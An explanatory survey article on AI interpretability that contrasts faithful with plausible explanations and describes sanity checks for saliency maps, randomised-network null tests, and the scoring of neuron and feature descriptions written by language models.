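# Explaining why an AI system reacted as it did, and whether the explanation is true

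## What it means to explain a model's reaction

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can understand, why an AI system does what it does. A system takes in an observation, such as an image, a question or the output of a software tool, and reacts with a label, an answer or an action. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but they don't write the rule that leads from an observation to a reaction. Training produces that rule by adjusting billions of numerical weights, so a bank can't find out why a model refused a loan by looking up a line of code.

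Methods for filling that gap range from heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a label, to language models that describe another model's internal state in sentences. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts such work by audience and by evidence. Explainability serves the people a decision affects, such as patients, while interpretability in the narrower sense serves researchers. Behavioural work looks only at inputs and outputs, while mechanistic work studies the computation in between. With all of these methods, a false account of the processing can be as convincing as a true one.

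### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which typically has two steps. The first, attention, lets each position draw information from the positions before it. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the list at "Tower" picks up information about "Eiffel". The second step transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the running list, so information from early layers can survive to the last one. The numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer are called the activations for that token at that layer.

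After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

For this prompt, "Paris" should be much more likely than any other next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a long answer takes thousands of these steps.

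Whoever runs the model can print all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled and hard to interpret. Chalmers puts the count at over 10,000 per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, so a 500-token page yields more than five million numbers for a single layer. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers. Researchers can look for features, which are directions in the activations that tend to correspond to one concept, but a person or a program then has to name each feature, and the name may be wrong.

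### Faithful, plausible, readable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the reaction, plausible if people find it convincing, and readable if a person can follow and check it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating these properties, often without stating which one they had measured.

An explanation can easily be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. A complete printout of weights and activations is faithful, but nobody can read it. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce readable, plausible sentences, but its training does not tie them to the model they are supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.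 They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. Anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight is arbitrary.

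Another invented case, a loan model, shows how far a false explanation can get on prediction alone. The model approves applicants by postcode and by nothing else. The explanation that the bank receives reads "high income". Among 100 applicants, income and postcode mostly go together:

| Applicants | High income? | Favoured postcode? | Decision expected from "high income" | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
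| 45 | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| 45 | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | yes | no | approve | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | refuse | approve |

The explanation is readable and plausible, because banks do care about income, and it correctly predicts 90 out of 100 decisions. But it is unfaithful, because the model decides by postcode. It is wrong about all ten applicants whose income and postcode point to different decisions, including five with good incomes whom the model turned down.

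How much credit should the 90 earn? Researchers call a reader's ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe it as a special case of faithfulness, though they use it mainly to capture usefulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn it into a score. Let *A* be the share of decisions that a reader predicts correctly on related inputs:

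score = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader. In the loan case, a reader who can only guess gets half the decisions right, so "high income" scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. On the ten awkward applicants alone, it scores (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's validity depends on the choice of test inputs.

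Such tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. But a model that went by income and one that went by postcode would agree on 90 of these applicants, and no test confined to those 90 could tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and they suggest judging how faithful it is for a particular task and range of inputs. Even by that standard, "high income" is a poor explanation, because it names the wrong cause for all 100 applicants, including the 90 whose outcome it predicts correctly.

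### Four checks

Nobody can compare an explanation directly with a model's true reasoning, so every test uses a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. Four checks recur in the research, and each catches errors that the others can miss.

The simplest method is to change the observation, for example by changing an applicant's postcode while keeping their income fixed, and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this method to images. An editing program removes one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and the researchers measure how much the model's answer probabilities change and check whether its explanation mentions the object. Across eight models, explanations sometimes omitted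 objects whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities and mentioned objects whose removal had hardly changed them. Because the editing itself might affect the answers, the researchers also ran pictures through the editor without removing anything, which produced smaller changes. Mayne and colleagues give a starker example in text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. Changing the observation shows which parts of it matter, but not how the model processes them internally.

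Researchers can go further by intervening on the model's internals. In steering, they add a vector, a list of numbers of matching length, to the model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This helps when two factors are correlated. Because income and postcode go together, a researcher could probably recover income from the loan model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. Pushing the activations towards the favoured postcode would change the model's decisions, but pushing them towards "high income" would not. Chalmers describes a real experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play Othello and found activations that tracked which tile was on which square. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. He also describes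 how Claude 3 Sonnet began to talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified one feature. Other bridges can activate that feature too, so a predicted change in behaviour does not prove that the feature's label fits exactly.

An explanation might also not draw on the model's internals. Researchers test for this by comparing it with the explanation of a reader who has no access to them. Somebody who knew a little about banks, but had never used the loan model, would also have guessed "high income". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies the comparison to verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations in words. On some of the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the verbaliser could get from the target model's input alone. Privileged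 information is whatever a reader cannot work out from input and output, and only tasks that require it can test whether a verbaliser conveys any. Mayne and colleagues ran a related comparison by replacing models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by outside models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five model families tested, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is small, since the outside models' explanations already scored between 28 and 33 per cent. An explanation that fails this comparison may still be true, but there is one less reason to think it came from the model's internals.

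Finally, researchers can run the method on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing about loans or anything else. If the method still returns much the same explanation, that explanation must come from the observation, the architecture, or the language model that wrote it. Passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is true, because an explanation can depend on the trained weights and still misdescribe what they do.

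### People who explain their own choices

Psychologists were comparing people's explanations of their own behavior with outsiders' guesses decades before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers, posing as consumer researchers, showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played any part. Citing position would have been a fairly faithful explanation, even though it would have sounded very implausible.

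Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause it and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. A false explanation produced this way is called a confabulation, meaning that the person presents it as a report and does not intend to deceive.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same paper, supports this theory better than the stockings do. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. They then rated the applicant and estimated how each fact had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had not read a file estimated how such facts would influence people in general. The two groups' estimates correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.99). For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, both the readers' estimates (0.94)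 and the outsiders' (0.98) closely matched the true effects. But for ratings of how much the readers liked her, their estimates correlated negatively with the true effects (−0.31). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's.

They conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that position was a cause of the decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. If so, the denials may not count against introspection. But that would be little help to someone auditing a loan model, who wants to know the cause.

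People also do much better in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine listed attributes, then stated how heavily they had weighed each one. Their stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy did clearly worse, so the participants passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. But their task was easier because every relevant attribute was listed, unlike position in the shop study, and they knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose.

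### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes that a full explanation would include a thought log, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, he argues, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, since a system might hold it as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition.

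A plain log of this kind might not show what the loan model based its approval on, because the model could represent an applicant's income without acting on it. Chalmers describes two extensions that come closer to showing this. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it, so the log would link the approval to the postcode but not to income. Mechanism logging would also record the internal mechanisms that produced each attitude.

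Chalmers grants that nobody can build such a system yet. A complete log may be impossible even in principle, because an AI that believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it, so he suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes. We also have no finished theory of what gives an internal state its content. If that content depends partly on the AI's surroundings, as many philosophers hold, then the activations alone do not determine it.

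The available tools also fall short. Classifiers trained to detect a proposition in a model's activations mostly need a researcher to specify the proposition in advance, and they work better for beliefs than for goals. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, identify concepts but don't show how they combine into propositions. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is already in sentences, but Chalmers notes that it is often unfaithful and probably leaves out a lot.

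Some critics deny that AI systems have beliefs or desires. He answers that the log could use less demanding notions of belief and desire, like those that apply to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. He accepts that an AI system's psychology may differ greatly from a person's, so familiar terms like "belief" could mislead readers of the log.

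## Heat maps over images, and the test with an untrained network

A heat map, or saliency map, is much narrower in scope than the thought log that Chalmers proposes, since it covers only one image and one label. A radiologist might use a heat map to check whether a classifier that reported pneumonia relied on the lungs or on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan.

### From derivative to brightness

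An image classifier turns a list of pixel values into one score for each label it knows. The simplest kind of map, the gradient map, takes the score *S* for one label and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel:

map value at pixel *i* = ∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when pixel *i* changes slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. Software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network. It then displays each one as brightness at its pixel's position, either ignoring minus signs or giving negative values their own colour.

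Take a classifier that sees only four pixels and adds them up with fixed weights:

*S* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ + *x*₄

In one image the top two pixels are bright (0.9 and 0.8) and the bottom two are dark (0.1 each), so *S* = 1.8 − 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.15. If the first pixel brightens from 0.9 to 1.0, the score rises by 0.2, so the derivative is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, the pixel's weight. If we ignore signs, the gradient map is 2, 1, 0.5, 1. A linear model like this has the same gradient map for every image, but in a deep network the derivatives vary because different images activate different units.

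A small derivative doesn't always mean that a pixel is unimportant. Once a score has levelled off, even the pixels that produced it may have derivatives near zero. Some methods address this by also using the pixel values. The simplest multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between those two images. Guided backpropagation makes the map cleaner by discarding negative values during the backward pass. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a type of layer that slides small filters across its input, and produces a coarse blob. Guided GradCAM sharpens the blob by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map.

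### Replacing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) complained in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods, and they devised a test that does not depend on it. They took Inception v3, a network trained to label photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end and working back toward the input. They redrew the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should degrade as the learned weights are replaced.

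Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same through the last stage, and smaller networks trained on digits and clothing gave the same result. An engineer who used either failed method to find out why a network had mislabelled a photograph would have got much the same map from a network that couldn't label photographs.

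Integrated Gradients and the simple product of derivative and pixel value gave a mixed result. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages. But when the researchers ranked the pixels from most negative to most positive, the ranking lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The four-pixel model shows how both things can be true at once:

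| Pixel | Value | Trained weight (gradient) | Gradient × value | Random weight (gradient) | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Top right | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With random weights, the brightest spot on the gradient map moves from the top left to the bottom left. Three of the four products change sign, but if the display ignores signs, the two largest values are still at the top because those pixels are bright. The product map therefore looks much the same, even though nothing in it comes from training.

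Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones because there is no rule to learn. For these networks, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

### Why an outline looks right

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no neural network and no training, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to convolution. In a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter across the image, the derivative at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the derivative is too. The pattern changes at the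 edge of a wing, so a line appears there, even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

A person who sees a bird outlined in a heat map will tend to assume that the network relied on the bird, since that is where a person would look. The viewer already knows what the right evidence is and trusts the map because it matches, much as a banker would trust an explanation that cited "high income".

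*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. In one of its tasks, each image contained a digit and a shape, and researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Its failure in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the use of photographs with one main object, where a map of the evidence nearly coincides with a map of the outlines. The method still fails on those photographs, which are the ones people usually want explained. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the derivatives unmodified during the backward pass responded to randomisation. This fits the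 2018 result, because guided backpropagation modifies them.

Even a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass the test, because new weights would give new noise.

### The salmon and the null hypothesis

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty will come out significant by chance.

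*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers keep making similar discoveries. Besides saliency maps, it lists reports of apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, measure how often it answers them wrongly, report the uncertainty, and compare the result with a null hypothesis. The obvious null is that a network with random weights would have done as well. To test it, they run the same method on *B* randomised copies of the network and compute

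*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies and none scoring as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adebayo's test is the same idea without the *p*-value.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. An untrained network still assigns each word its own list of numbers, and enough of that information passes through the random layers for a probe to learn from it. The trained layers may therefore contain the information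 without having added any of it.

A third experiment gave more support to the original claim. Earlier researchers had found that they could read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the later layers did much better than copies with randomised layers, though much of the geographic information was already present in the lists of numbers representing the place names.

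I find no good case against running such a comparison, which is cheap and would have caught guided backpropagation.

 

The paper itself calls this comparison "a low bar", though. Its example is a network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. The network behaves the same with either unit switched off, so "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" both fit perfectly. Comparing the network with random copies cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers need a further test, such as forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which rules out B alone, and the same experiment on B rules out A alone.

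The paper also claims that most common interpretability questions have several incompatible answers that fit equally well. It infers this from a survey of failures and a toy example, and calls its framework tentative. It exempts exploratory work and studies of what users understand.

### When the explanation is a sentence

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text, and they can also write out their reasons. A written reason can name a feature that a heat map can only highlight, such as the strings of a racket, but it can also describe things that aren't in the image.

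Leaving out the image tests whether such explanations depend on it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When asked to diagnose absent scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average without the images, and their descriptions of the missing images read no differently from descriptions of real ones.

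This doesn't show that the models ignore images they do receive, because the wording of a benchmark question often reveals the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Models also differ greatly in how often they answer without a usable image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave blank images to nine models with downloadable weights. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72 per cent.

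Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, kept the image and changed the evidence that the explanation cited. In one case a model said it recognised a racket by its stringed surface. An editing program replaced the strings with a solid surface, and the model, asked again, gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The answer doesn't have to change for a model to pass. If it identified a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it may still answer "car" after the headlights disappear, but it may not go on citing them. A language model judged whether each new answer and explanation fitted the edited image. The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs on everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, with up to two edits each:

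| Model | Average share of edits passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 |

Even the best model failed 40 per cent of the time, and its score fell to about 0.54 when GPT-5.2 chose the evidence to edit and did the judging. These failures are of different kinds. A model that cites missing strings has described the image falsely, but it may have misperceived the racket and accurately reported what it perceived. Researchers would have to look at its activations to tell whether the error was in its perception or its report.

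The object-removal experiments in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* work in the other direction, starting from what changed the answer. When removing an object flipped the answer, explanations written after the answer mentioned that object in 51 per cent of cases, and reasoning written before the answer did so in 44 per cent, across all the models and both datasets. A cruder score in the same study is above 0.85 for every model, but only because it counts every unflipped answer as a success.

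The editing program accounts for some of these omissions. In a check on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, removing an object flipped 13.8 per cent of the answers that followed written reasoning, but running the editor without removing anything flipped 8 per cent. For answers given before the explanation, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. So for some of the flips, the explanation may have been right to leave the object out.

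Another approach is to build the link between explanation and prediction into the system. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for a program that reads emotions from faces in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. The program estimates which facial muscle movements are present, predicts the emotion from those estimates, and steers its text generator away from naming any movement with a low estimate. Deleting a movement from the estimates removes it from the explanation, which did not happen when the generator wrote freely. But the estimates and the assumed links between movements and emotions can still be wrong. When the researchers learned those links from data, the movements that drove the predictions agreed poorly with the ones actually present in the face (0.24). Agreement rose to 0.59 only when they used links that experts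 had already verified.

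## Descriptions of neurons and features written by another model

Heat maps and written reasons explain one reaction at a time. Researchers can also try to describe the parts of a network once and then look up which parts were active in any reaction. In a language model, neurons are the obvious parts to start with. Each neuron in the second step of a layer combines the numbers at one position into a single number, its activation. A person can guess what a neuron responds to by reading the text that activates it most, but nobody has time to do that for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

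### Describe, predict, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. Bills and colleagues ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through it, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and then took three steps for each neuron:

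1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts with the strongest activations, sees the activation of each token, and writes a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some excerpts without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

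If *a* stands for the real activations, *p* for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

Suppose a neuron responds to days of the week, but GPT-4 has described it as "words about days and times". On five tokens, the result might be:

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real − average | Predicted − average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
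| see | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| you | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| on | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| night | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

The products add up to 20, and the squared differences add up to 48 and 30, so *r* = 20 / √(48 × 30) ≈ 0.53. With the description "days of the week", GPT-4 might predict 10 for "Friday" and 0 for everything else, which scores 0.97. Predicting 8 instead of 10 would score the same, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

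OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and said that the vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. OpenAI said that most of these well-described neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, although scores rose when it revised them using counterexamples.

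Even the low scores may overstate the quality of the descriptions. The test for each neuron uses ten excerpts, five with its strongest activations and five picked at random, and the published files list the strongest five first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on 400 of the neurons. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the others, without using any description, scored 0.227. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which gives it an advantage, but the result shows how much of the score can come from knowing which excerpts are the active ones.

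### From neurons to features

The scores might be poor because GPT-4 described the neurons badly, or because neurons are hard to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 100 neurons from an ordinary network and then used its descriptions to judge whether each neuron was active in new excerpts. It was right 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a network built so that only a few neurons can be active at once, it was right 86.6 per cent of the time. For an ordinary network as wide as the sparse one, it was right 66.7 per cent of the time, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons.

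Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction (a particular mix of neurons) instead of its own neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts, with Paris in the direction (1, 0), winter in (0, 1) and cheese in (0.6, 0.8). Cheese at strength 5 would produce the activations (3, 4). Someone who studied one neuron at a time would find that the first responds to Paris and cheese, and the second to winter and cheese.

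A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a strength *z*ⱼ for each of many features, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the feature directions *d*ⱼ in those amounts to make a copy, *x̂* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ (plus a constant). In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

The squared distance penalises bad copies, and the sum, weighted by a constant λ, penalises the use of many features at once. The autoencoder could copy (3, 4) perfectly as 3 of Paris plus 4 of winter, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of cheese, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the cheese feature.

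*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply this method to language models. The autoencoders have since become very large. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained some with 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that represents each token with 2,304 numbers at that layer.

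An autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. A feature from a real model may therefore be easier to describe than a neuron without being a unit that the model uses.

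### Labelling features now

A language model still has to describe each of an autoencoder's features, usually from examples where the feature is strongly active. Scoring a description by predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of computation, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that large models could have hundreds of millions of features to describe. It introduced two tests that take less computation and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads a description and an excerpt and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

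Korznikov and colleagues used detection to score descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from up to 15 of the excerpts that activated each feature most strongly. A separate copy of the model then used the description to judge which of 100 other excerpts activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths. For one common type of autoencoder, the copy was right 90 per cent of the time on average.

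Shortcuts affect the newer tests too. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their descriptions. Language models had scored 0.838 on average, where chance is 0.5. Neuronpedia had cropped its excerpts around the strongest activation, so the most active token was nearly always the ninth of 17. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens had been marked, and the rule scored 0.880 under a different assumption about the inactive excerpts.

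The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also cut new excerpts at random points and asked Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict activations. Jev's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions, but at only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features. So the descriptions contain information about the features, but a high fuzzing score alone doesn't establish how much.

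### Fitting only the strongest activations

A description based only on a neuron's strongest activations can easily be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

The simulation score often misses descriptions that are too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in a test excerpt. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵), so the false description would almost always get a perfect score.

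To measure such errors, the researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers put these into sentences to test whether the neuron responded. It responded to 64 per cent of them. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and the description covered only half of those. In their examples, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

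Descriptions of features have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scores fell considerably when the test used only random excerpts, though features still scored higher than the alternatives.

Researchers have responded by using examples from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model writing the description up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. Its test includes excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one described, and two models from different companies judge each other's descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model predict how strongly each document activates the feature on a scale of several levels, so a description that fits only the strongest examples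 should do badly.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent test and revise its own descriptions of features. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not, and the agent uses the results to improve the description in up to ten rounds. Its descriptions of 100 Gemma features scored 91.4 per cent on a measure that combines both kinds of prompt, compared with 78.3 per cent for an earlier agent. The test is a good check for descriptions that are slightly too broad, but all the prompts stay close to the description, so it could still miss an unrelated trigger like the sentence about Philadelphia.

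### When a feature is active and what it does

An accurate account of when a neuron is active can still leave out what it does. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested what neurons do by swapping their activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions mentioned the concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answers no more often than swapping random ones. Neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant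 words, and not on others, had much larger effects, so GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. These effects came from hundreds of neurons together, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

Features can mislead in the same way. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Some features responded much more strongly to one name than to others, so labelling them with that name would have seemed safe. In the model's raw scores, the correct name led the wrong one by an average of 3.73, and switching off one feature reduced that lead by only 0.7. With fifteen switched off together, the model still got 98 per cent of the sentences right. The more sharply a feature singled out a name, the less it tended to affect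 the answer (a correlation of −0.56). This is one researcher's work on one task in a very small model, but it clearly shows features carrying information the model does not need.

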